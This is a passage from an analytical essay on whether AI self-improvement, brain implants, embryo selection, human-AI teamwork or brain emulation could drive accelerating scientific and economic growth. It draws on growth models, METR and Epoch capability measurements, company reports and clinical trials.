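| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | An elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It slowed after 1970 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly | Negative |
| Information technology makes up more of all capital | Its share rose, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
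| Industries that use better technology show hidden gains | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative |

The last test addresses a common complaint that official statistics miss the benefits of phones and free apps. Nordhaus accepted that the statistics miss some of them. But if unmeasured improvements in technology were very large, other industries should have become more productive without any visible cause, and in general they hadn't.

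He concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, which summarises the version he published in 2021, puts it no earlier than 2100. His evidence that it wasn't happening yet is good, but his evidence for the date is much weaker. He extended the rise in capital's share in a straight line until it reached 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation. Under the hypothesis he was testing, the rise should speed up, so a straight line will tend to put the date too late. Growth in the simulation also takes about 70 years to go off the chart, and the economy looks fairly ordinary for much of that time. His data stop between 2012 and 2015, before anyone used large language models at work.

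### Why a curve needs a mechanism

Roodman's long acceleration and the recent slowdown fit together once people enter the equations as something the economy produces. In his theoretical model, output $Y$ depends on technology $A$, capital $K$, population $P$ and skills $H$:

$$Y = A\,K^{0.3}P^{0.3}H^{0.3}.$$

If capital, population and skills all grow in proportion to output, then $Y$ is proportional to $A \times Y^{0.9}$, and therefore to $A^{10}$. A small improvement in technology eventually supports a much larger economy, with far more money for research. Growth can therefore explode as long as $\beta$ is below 10. When Roodman reworked the American data of Bloom and his co-authors to suit this model, he got a $\beta$ of 4, so growth could still explode even with ideas getting harder to find quite quickly.

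If higher output no longer leads to more people or skills, and only capital keeps growing with it, the same algebra makes $Y$ proportional to $A^{1.43}$. An explosion then requires $\beta$ below 1.43. A value of 4 is far too high, so growth slows down instead of exploding, even though research gets harder at the same rate as in the first case.

In reality the change was less complete, because richer countries do educate more people. But the calculation shows why we can't predict what happens next from two thousand years of data. For most of that time, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the fall in birth rates in this way to explain both the acceleration of world output over 10,000 years and the steady growth in output per person in the leading economies over 150 years.

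Machines that could do researchers' work might restore the missing link between economic output and the amount of research, because companies can build more of them whenever they have the money. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* makes a similar point, that limits set by human biology may not hold if machines can replace human labour. The historical curve becomes relevant again only if AI can replace people in research, which records of population and output cannot show.

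## Measurements of AI and of its part in AI research

AI's rapid improvement does not by itself establish premise 1, because companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips, which would improve their models even if AI contributed nothing to its own development. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) makes the stronger claim that the company already works faster because it hands a growing share of AI development to AI. Researchers have measured the speed of improvement fairly well, but they have much less evidence about how much of it AI causes.

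### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests become too easy too quickly to measure a trend. Stanford HAI (2026), an AI research institute, found that models now take only months to master tests that were meant to stay hard for years. In one test that Anthropic describes, an AI system has to rerun the analysis behind a published paper and reproduce its results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

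METR measures the length of tasks instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, which ranged from one second to 16 hours. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. With $t$ for the human time, $h$ for the 50% horizon and $b$ for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

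$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}.$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. Suppose $b = 1$ and the horizon is eight hours. The model then completes 94% of half-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is two hours. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the 80% horizon.

A time horizon measures how many hours a person would take to do a task, and the model may need far fewer. Anthropic blurs this distinction in its essay when it describes METR as finding that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours.

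| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from a table that METR published in January 2026 with a new version of its test. A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so the values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high.

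### How fast the horizon doubles

All the published trends fitted to these data show rapid growth, but their doubling times range from three months to seven. In its 2025 paper, METR gave a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019 and suspected a faster pace since 2024. For the new version of the test, METR (2026) calculated doubling times from several starting dates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic's essay gives a round figure.

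| Source and period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 paper, since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR in January 2026, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR in January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR in January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| UK AI Security Institute, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| Anthropic | about 4 months | 8-fold |

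Over two years, the slowest of these trends gives an 11-fold increase and the fastest nearly 300-fold. The 89-day figure covers the shortest period, so it depends on the fewest models. A doubling time of about four months is a reasonable middle estimate, though the horizon rose faster than that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, by roughly twelvefold in a year.

One weakness of the long trend is that its early part still depends on old estimates. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models for the new version, partly because some were no longer available and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed different software to attempt the tasks. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error.

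The doubling time has probably shortened since 2019, as it would under hyperbolic growth. A single switch from one exponential to a steeper one would fit the data about as well. Results from the newest models can't show which pattern is right, because the test is too easy to measure those models accurately.

METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, as well as shorter and longer ones. Its longest tasks take people about 16 hours. Once a model succeeds at most of those, the fitted curve reaches 50% beyond the range of the data, and one more success or failure on a long task can move the estimate by many hours. METR therefore gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview, which it placed "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. Making new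 tasks is expensive because it requires paying experts to spend days or weeks on each one.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all the tasks come from software engineering or research. METR also made rougher estimates for other fields. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were dozens of times shorter than those for software, and self-driving improved much more slowly. Those figures are now old. The narrow range of tasks matters little for premise 2, because AI research consists largely of software work, but it matters a great deal for premise 3.

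### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the 16-hour ceiling by combining many tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates a difficulty for each test and a capability for each model. It can put them all on one scale because enough models took both the easy tests used for old models and the hard tests used for new ones.

The best score on the index was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, up from about 8. The rate has been roughly steady since then. Epoch's September 2026 update gives 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra works out at about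 16 points a year.

The speed-up began in April 2024, when AI systems wrote very little of the code at the leading laboratories, which is evidence against AI having caused it. A likelier cause is that companies started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Over the following two years, AI came to do most of the coding at Anthropic, but the index kept rising at about the same rate.

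That is only weak evidence against a strong feedback loop. Discoveries may have become harder just as AI began to help, so that progress would have slowed without it. The benefit may also take many months to appear, because a model released today reflects research done a year ago. The choice of scale matters too, as it does with chess ratings, so a straight line on the index could hide acceleration or a slowdown in the underlying abilities.

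### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Outsiders can test released models, but only the companies can observe how they use AI in their own research. Anthropic has published the most.

Fortune (2026) reported two of its figures: Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. gentic.news describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff in which the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold.

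To measure judgement, Anthropic compared the next step a model proposed during a research session with the step a person had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing one step well is easier than choosing a project, and Anthropic says people are still better at deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach.

In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic graded its research and development work by how much of it the AI does. At the level it calls AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, so a change in how Claude judges its own contribution could look like a change in the contribution itself.

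Even if the ratings are accurate, the share of the work that Claude leads does not show how much faster the work gets done. If a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about a third faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, if people delegate the least important tasks first.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, a trade news site, a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A system that needs this help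 can be very useful, but it falls far short of Good's machine.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic addressed acceleration again when it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which listed new warnings about AI research among the risks to investors.

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that a future Anthropic model might soon cross the threshold that the company's safety policy defines for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of progress. Anthropic had not found that any existing model had crossed it, though it was still evaluating the data. The company did not expect to be able to let Claude design frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, and it was considering changing its policy to keep people in control.

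Anthropic also admitted that it had been slow to notice large increases in its speed of development and might be again, according to the translated passage in 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since a company with full access to its own records apparently cannot tell how fast it is developing at the time, outsiders should be cautious about what they infer from a few published percentages.

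Sceptics in that report quoted no counter-evidence, but they had a fair point about motive. A prospectus is also an advertisement, and investors may pay more for a company that is about to automate research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to automate AI research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Lawyers also write risk warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, so they have reason to include dangers that may never happen. These motives do not make the statement false, but both would lead Anthropic to mention acceleration even on weak evidence.

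The same documents show that Anthropic's spending on computing also grew. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it spent $7.3 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes a further $5 billion for short-term computing in the third quarter. Some of this capacity serves customers, but any study that credits AI with Anthropic's progress has to subtract the progress that came from the extra computing.

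### Estimates of the speed-up itself

Anthropic had earlier reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September with Claude Mythos 5.1, rated the model "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers. The model's effect on the speed of internal research was in line with existing trends, and METR's outside testing gave consistent results.

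METR then assessed the acceleration at Anthropic directly, in a report of 5 November linked from Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), METR estimated that, with an unreleased model, AI made Anthropic's research and development about 1.9 times as fast, just short of a doubling, and possibly up to 3 times as fast. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, which it released a few days after the report, had not reached the threshold in the company's policy, a decision that Mowshowitz disputes.

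The METR estimate is the best available evidence for premise 1, because it concerns research speed and comes from outside the company. If it is right, nearly half of Anthropic's current pace is due to AI. It does not show that the loop can sustain itself, which requires a gain of 15% per index point under Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. A 1.9-fold gain spread over the 16 points they used comes to about 4% per point, and a threefold gain to about 7%. The estimate is also consistent with the steady rise in Epoch's index, because an unreleased model has had little time to influence the models that Epoch can test.

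### Tests on real research

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technologist and author Ramez Naam looks for signs of acceleration in OpenAI's results and argues that models' performance on real research tasks from inside the company has been flat. If so, general scores can rise while the ability that the self-improvement loop depends on hardly improves. But performance could also look flat because the remaining tasks are much harder than the solved ones, so that a model can improve a lot before it solves another.

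In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on complete research projects. They took questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering without human help. The papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

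Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. Still, competent engineering combined with unacceptable research fits Anthropic's remark that people keep their advantage in judgement. It also suggests that the next bottleneck will be deciding which experiments were worth running, since laboratories can now produce many more of them.

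METR's trials of programmers are older, but they are still the best experiments on whether AI makes skilled people faster. In the first, published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

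That result applies only to the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% sooner with AI, and new recruits about 4% sooner, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some did not take part, and others withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

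### Why output is a poor measure of research speed

Companies probably count code because it is easy to count. But AI can write long programs with little effort, so a company can generate eight times as much code without learning eight times as much. GitHub, where programmers store and share software, was handling 275 million saved changes a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but that count does not measure how much the software improved.

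The Next Web also reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about speeding up one part of a process. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If writing code took half of the engineers' time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would go 1.8 times as fast. If it took 30% of their time, the whole job would go only 1.4 times as fast. Even these speedups would require reviewers to keep up with the extra code.

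The frequency of releases is no better a guide to the speed of progress. Anthropic released versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Mythos ten weeks apart, but a company can divide the same progress into more versions, and it may release one early because a rival has just released something. If Epoch's index rises by 15 points a year, a company could release fifteen models a year, each as small a step as Claude Opus 4.8, without progress speeding up.

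Self-ratings have a worse record than either, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic's staff had better tools and may well be right that they gained something. But a fourfold increase in output can include reports, charts and side projects that nobody would have bothered with before, and these may add little to the next model.

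A better measure would start from research results, such as how much less computing a new training method needs to reach a fixed score. A laboratory could randomly assign similar projects to teams using its newest model and teams using the model from a year earlier, with equal computing budgets. Reviewers who did not know which team had produced each method would then check whether it still worked on larger models. If the teams with the newer model needed eight months to reach the same result that took the others twelve, a year of AI progress would have made research 1.5 times as fast.

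Comparing new models with old ones also avoids the trouble METR had in finding people willing to work without AI. Repeating the experiment each year would show whether the feedback was getting stronger. The experiment would be expensive, and a laboratory in a race may be reluctant to give half its teams an outdated model. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could run it or at least check the records, including those of failed projects. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has committed to accepting such evaluators even if its competitors do not.

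## Experiments on enhancing human intelligence

METR's trials of programmers show how hard it is to find out whether a tool makes skilled people faster. Intelligence amplification needs the same kind of evidence. It satisfies premise 1 only if it makes people better at research than healthy, well-equipped researchers already are, so restoring a lost ability is not enough.

### How an implant turns brain activity into words

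Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A fine electrode pushed about a millimetre into the brain's surface picks up spikes from nearby neurons, and software searches for patterns that go with particular movements.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thoroughly documented case. The participant has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls speech. Every 20 milliseconds the system counts the spikes at each electrode and measures the strength of the signal, which gives 512 numbers. A neural network converts these into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English, and language models then pick the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The man has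 to try to speak, usually by mouthing the words silently, because the electrodes record his commands to his muscles rather than his thoughts in general.

He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, averaging 56 words a minute, compared with about six using a head-controlled mouse. He rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly right, which leaves about 8% wrong. Word accuracy exceeded 99% when he repeated sentences from a screen, so laboratory scores overstate how well the system works in conversation. It still worked well enough for him to keep a full-time job.

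Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a typing implant that decodes the finger movements a user attempts on a displayed keyboard. One of the two participants reached 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of words wrong. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, he had started at about a third of that speed and improved with practice while the decoder's design stayed the same, so part of the gain came from his own learning.

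Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has more participants but publishes less detail. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), citing the company's own figures, reports 21 participants in January 2026 and typing speeds of up to 40 words a minute. By November the company counted more than 30 participants. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports the company's announcement that American regulators had approved a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that could support an application to sell the device.

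The table compares these speeds with some ordinary ones. The figures for earlier speech implants and for people without a disability come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

| Way of communicating | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| Head-controlled mouse, the participant with ALS | 6 |
| Typing implant, top speed | 22 |
| Typing on a smartphone, no disability | 36 |
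| Neuralink typing, top speed claimed | 40 |
| Speech implant at home, average | 56 |
| Two earlier speech implants | 62 and 78 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 |

The best implants allow faster communication than typing on a phone, but a healthy person can speak two to three times as fast as any implant allows.

### What more bandwidth would buy

Vinge suggested in 1993 that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, which is a higher rate than necessary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that speech in each of 17 languages carries about 39 bits per second. A man with ALS can hold a job while communicating at 56 words a minute, or about 14 bits per second if 160 words a minute carries 39.

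Pointing is the only task in which an implant may have matched or slightly exceeded normal performance, and pointing slightly faster would not help a researcher make discoveries noticeably sooner. Neuralink reports that a healthy person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second, that several of its participants have reached that range, and that one exceeded 10 in his first week. The participant with ALS reached 2.9 bits per second in a test with small targets. With larger targets, he did better with an ordinary eye tracker (2.6) than with the implant (1.7).

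The implant company Paradromics claims a much higher rate, more than 200 bits per second, in *Think Fast*. Its engineers played sequences of tones to sheep and worked out from the animals' brain activity which tones they had heard. This is a fair test of how much the electrodes can record, as the company intended. It does not establish how much a person could communicate, because the experimenters supplied all the information and the sheep did not have to choose or express anything.

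In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why recording more from the brain may not make a person think faster. An interface may record an enormous amount of data, but software can decode only part of it, and the user wants to express only part of what is decoded. A word can be active in the brain's language areas because someone is about to say it, or because they have just read it or decided not to say it. The more the electrodes pick up, the more the user has to select and confirm. Jiang relies on a survey of human behaviour by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that people typing, moving or memorising make distinctions that affect the outcome at only about 10 bits per second. If decisions form at that rate, a faster connection would be idle most of the time.

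Other researchers dispute the figure of 10 bits, and the estimate for speech is about four times as high. Jiang also concedes that nobody has measured how fast plans form in the head, so they may form faster than the body can carry them out. But even a large increase in output speed would help research little, because someone can read a 6,000-word scientific paper aloud in under 40 minutes, while the work behind it usually takes months.

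An interface that fed information into the brain might do more for a researcher. Vinge proposed connecting to the optic nerve at about a million bits per second. That is a tenth of one estimate of a healthy retina's output, so even a perfect link would carry less than the eye already does. Nobody has come close to building one. The longest study of electrical stimulation inside the human brain described in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) followed five people for two to ten years, and its main achievement was to produce artificial sensations of touch. Jiang argues that skills would be especially hard to write into a brain. A pianist's brain adjusts to the pianist's own hands, muscles and hearing through years of practice, and a pattern copied from its cortex would have to suit the recipient's.

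The risks of surgery are another reason for healthy people to avoid implants. From 2004 to 2021 the BrainGate research programme, which also ran the speech and typing trials, followed 14 people with implants. Xing and colleagues report 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. About half of the 68 were skin problems around the incision or the connector on the skull, and no deep infection required hospital treatment. A patient who cannot speak may well accept these risks, but a healthy scientist would take them for little or no benefit. Implants can also lose contact with neurons. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* quotes Musk as saying that the company's first implant worked at only 10 to 15% of its capacity, although Neuralink reports better signals in most later patients.

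Each round of improvement to the hardware takes years. Neuralink operated on its first patient in January 2024 and got approval for its pivotal trial almost three years later. Software improves faster. Card and colleagues replaced their participant's speech decoder about 20 months after his operation, without touching the electrodes. The new decoder was a transformer, the kind of neural network that large language models use, and that improvement came from AI research. None of these trials measured whether an implant made anyone better at designing implants or at any other research.

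Swetlitz, Rai and Tong report in *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi fantasy* that only hundreds of people have ever received a brain-computer interface, and that some wealthy backers are betting on a consumer product that would give its users superhuman powers. The trials so far support medical use much better than they support the prospect of such a product.

### Choosing among embryos

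Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells from each one, add up the estimated effects of many genetic variants, and rank the embryos by predicted IQ. The estimates come from studies that compare the DNA and test scores of large numbers of adults.

The expected gain depends on how many embryos there are and how much their predicted scores differ. If the predictor explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in IQ, the gain from implanting the best of $n$ embryos is

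$$G = e_n \times 15 \times \sqrt{R^2/2}.$$

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and $e_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. The formula halves $R^2$ because only about half of the genetic variance in a population occurs among children of the same parents. For ten embryos, $e_n$ is 1.54, so a predictor that explains 5% of the variance gives $1.54 \times 15 \times \sqrt{0.025}$, or about 3.7 points.

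| Embryos | Gain if the predictor explains 5% | Gain if it explains 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 15.3 |

The right-hand column is close to a ceiling for this kind of predictor. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that common genetic variants could explain at least 33% of the variance in existing test scores, and put the upper limit for the best of ten embryos at 9 points. The benefit of extra embryos soon shrinks, and going from ten to a hundred adds less than going from one to ten.

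Real gains would be smaller than the table suggests. Predictors trained on unrelated adults partly pick up differences in upbringing, because parents who carry variants associated with high scores also tend to give their children more schooling. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. If it made up half of the 5%, the gain from ten embryos would fall to 2.6 points. Many couples also have fewer than ten usable embryos, and with five the gain would be about 2 points, which is less than a person's score commonly varies between tests. Predictors usually work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants, and a variant that raises test scores may also harm health.

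Even an average gain of 3.7 IQ points across a whole generation would roughly double the number of people with an IQ above 145. That would benefit science if such people make a disproportionate share of discoveries. But the doubling would require nearly every couple to use IVF and produce ten embryos. If one couple in ten did so, the number would rise by about a tenth.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) took the idea seriously because they regarded human ability as a major input to scientific progress. In the abstract, they expected the effects over the next 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic, though they wrote that the effects could be large over several generations of about 25 years each.

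### Iterated selection and gene editing

In 2009, Shulman proposed a way to avoid the long wait between human generations. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would pick the best embryos, grow stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. It could then select again without waiting for anyone to grow up. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says that this could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations in a fraction of one human generation. Ten rounds at 3.7 IQ points each would add 37 points, or about two and a half standard deviations.

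That total assumes that each round works as well as the first, but each round would leave fewer differences between embryos to select from. The predictor would probably become less accurate too, because it was trained on adults with ordinary combinations of variants, and after several rounds the embryos would have combinations that no tested adult had. Nobody could check the result until the children were old enough to take a test. The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, which remains very difficult. Even if laboratories overcome it, the method would shorten only the selection, because the last embryo would still have to grow into an adult.

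Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA instead of choosing between embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. He had targeted a single gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so an editor would have to make many changes without damaging anything else. If each change added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 10 points would take fifty correct edits.

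Editing also requires better knowledge than selection does. Selection can use a variant that has no effect itself but lies near one that does, because embryos tend to inherit the two together. Editing only the first variant would do nothing. Researchers often know which stretch of DNA is associated with higher scores but not which variant in it is responsible, so they can't simply use today's predictors as a list of edits to make.

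### People working with AI

Teams of people and computers have none of these biological delays, and researchers have tested them in hundreds of experiments. The results depend heavily on what the team is compared with. *Augmentation* means that a person with AI does better than the same person without it. *Synergy* means that the two together do better than either would alone, which is what Vinge hoped for when he proposed teams of humans and chess programs.

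Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so an average performer with AI would beat about 70% of people working without it. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same three researchers found a similar pattern in 2024 with mostly older kinds of AI, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.23 against the better of the two.

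AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so it may contain unnoticed errors. Experiments that test the AI alone may also differ from those that don't. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because even if the person and the AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any given experiment, and the team is compared with whichever scored higher. But teams fell short consistently across two largely separate sets of studies, which is hard to explain by luck alone.

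*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how people can make a good AI system's results worse. Some accept wrong advice because it sounds authoritative, some reject right advice they do not understand, and some stop paying attention after a long run of correct answers. The better the AI is, the more often an intervention replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In the 2024 data cited by *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), human-AI teams outperformed the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when that partner was the human, and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

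Better-designed teamwork may close some of the gap. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that such comparisons between studies do not establish a cause. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies behind the 2024 figures. Explanations from the AI were associated with synergy when participants later learned whether the answers were right, and with losses when they did not. People seem to need that feedback to learn when to trust the system. Researchers often wait months for such feedback, and sometimes never get it.

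Vinge was right that teams of people and computers could beat both people and programs at chess, but only while the person could still improve on the program's moves. In 1998, five years after his proposal, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both sides had computer assistance. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament in which some of the other teams included grandmasters. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust. Chess programs have since improved so much that a person who overrules one will usually make the move worse.

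Open-ended research appears to be at the earlier stage. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested still fell short on judgement, which leaves useful work for a human partner. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is for people and AI working together, so it supports premise 1 for intelligence amplification as well as for AI. Working with AI is also the only kind of amplification with a short improvement cycle, because a new model can arrive every few months. If AI's judgement becomes as good as people's, human partners may stop adding anything, as happened in chess, and research would continue to speed up without amplification.

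### Networks of people

In 1993 Vinge thought the internet was advancing faster than any other project on his list and that people vastly underestimated its power. He saw it as a way to combine machines with millions of human minds. It has since connected almost every working scientist, which makes it by far the largest trial of collective intelligence as a proposed trigger of a singularity.

The internet did not set off runaway progress. Nordhaus's figures show that American productivity growth stayed slow while the web spread through offices and laboratories. Growth might have been slower still without the internet, but there is no way to test this. Networks let people find each other's results and divide up work, but someone still has to read the results and have the next idea. Better collaboration software may change a field's habits within a few years, but it does not make the people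 in it think faster.

### Small gains for many researchers

Robin Hanson expects people to use up the easy ways of improving their minds first, after which further gains will be harder to achieve. The results above mostly fit that view. Choosing from ten embryos gives more than half the benefit of choosing from a hundred, and implants offer little more once they have restored normal speech. A reasonable reply is that a modest gain for millions of researchers might speed up science more than a very large gain for a few.

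An aid that made every researcher 10% more productive would have the same effect in the feedback equation as 10% more research input, so discoveries would arrive up to 10% faster. The extra speed would fade as the remaining discoveries got harder, leaving technology ahead of where it would otherwise have been by a factor of $1.1^r$. This lasting lead is 3% with the $r$ of about 0.3 implied by Bloom's figures for the American economy, and 10% with an $r$ of 1. The number of researchers working on Moore's law grew by about 7% a year, so the same productivity gain would have been equivalent to less than a year and a half of hiring.

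Such a gain would be valuable, and it would make premise 1 true in a weak sense. To keep progress accelerating, however, researchers would need more such gains in quick succession, and implants and embryo selection are too slow to supply them.

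## Experiments on brain emulation and molecular nanotechnology

A company could copy an emulated brain without needing a new operation or childhood for each copy, and molecular nanotechnology would allow the same kind of copying for factories. Nobody has built either technology, so the evidence comes from work on small brains and small numbers of atoms, and from calculations of what would follow if the full versions worked.

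### How to turn a brain into a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well, but it would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one that the diary leaves out. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or lack it.

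The first step in brain emulation is to scan the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. In the second step, software lines up the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. The third step is to run the map as a program. In the usual model, each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and sends out a spike when the total crosses a threshold.

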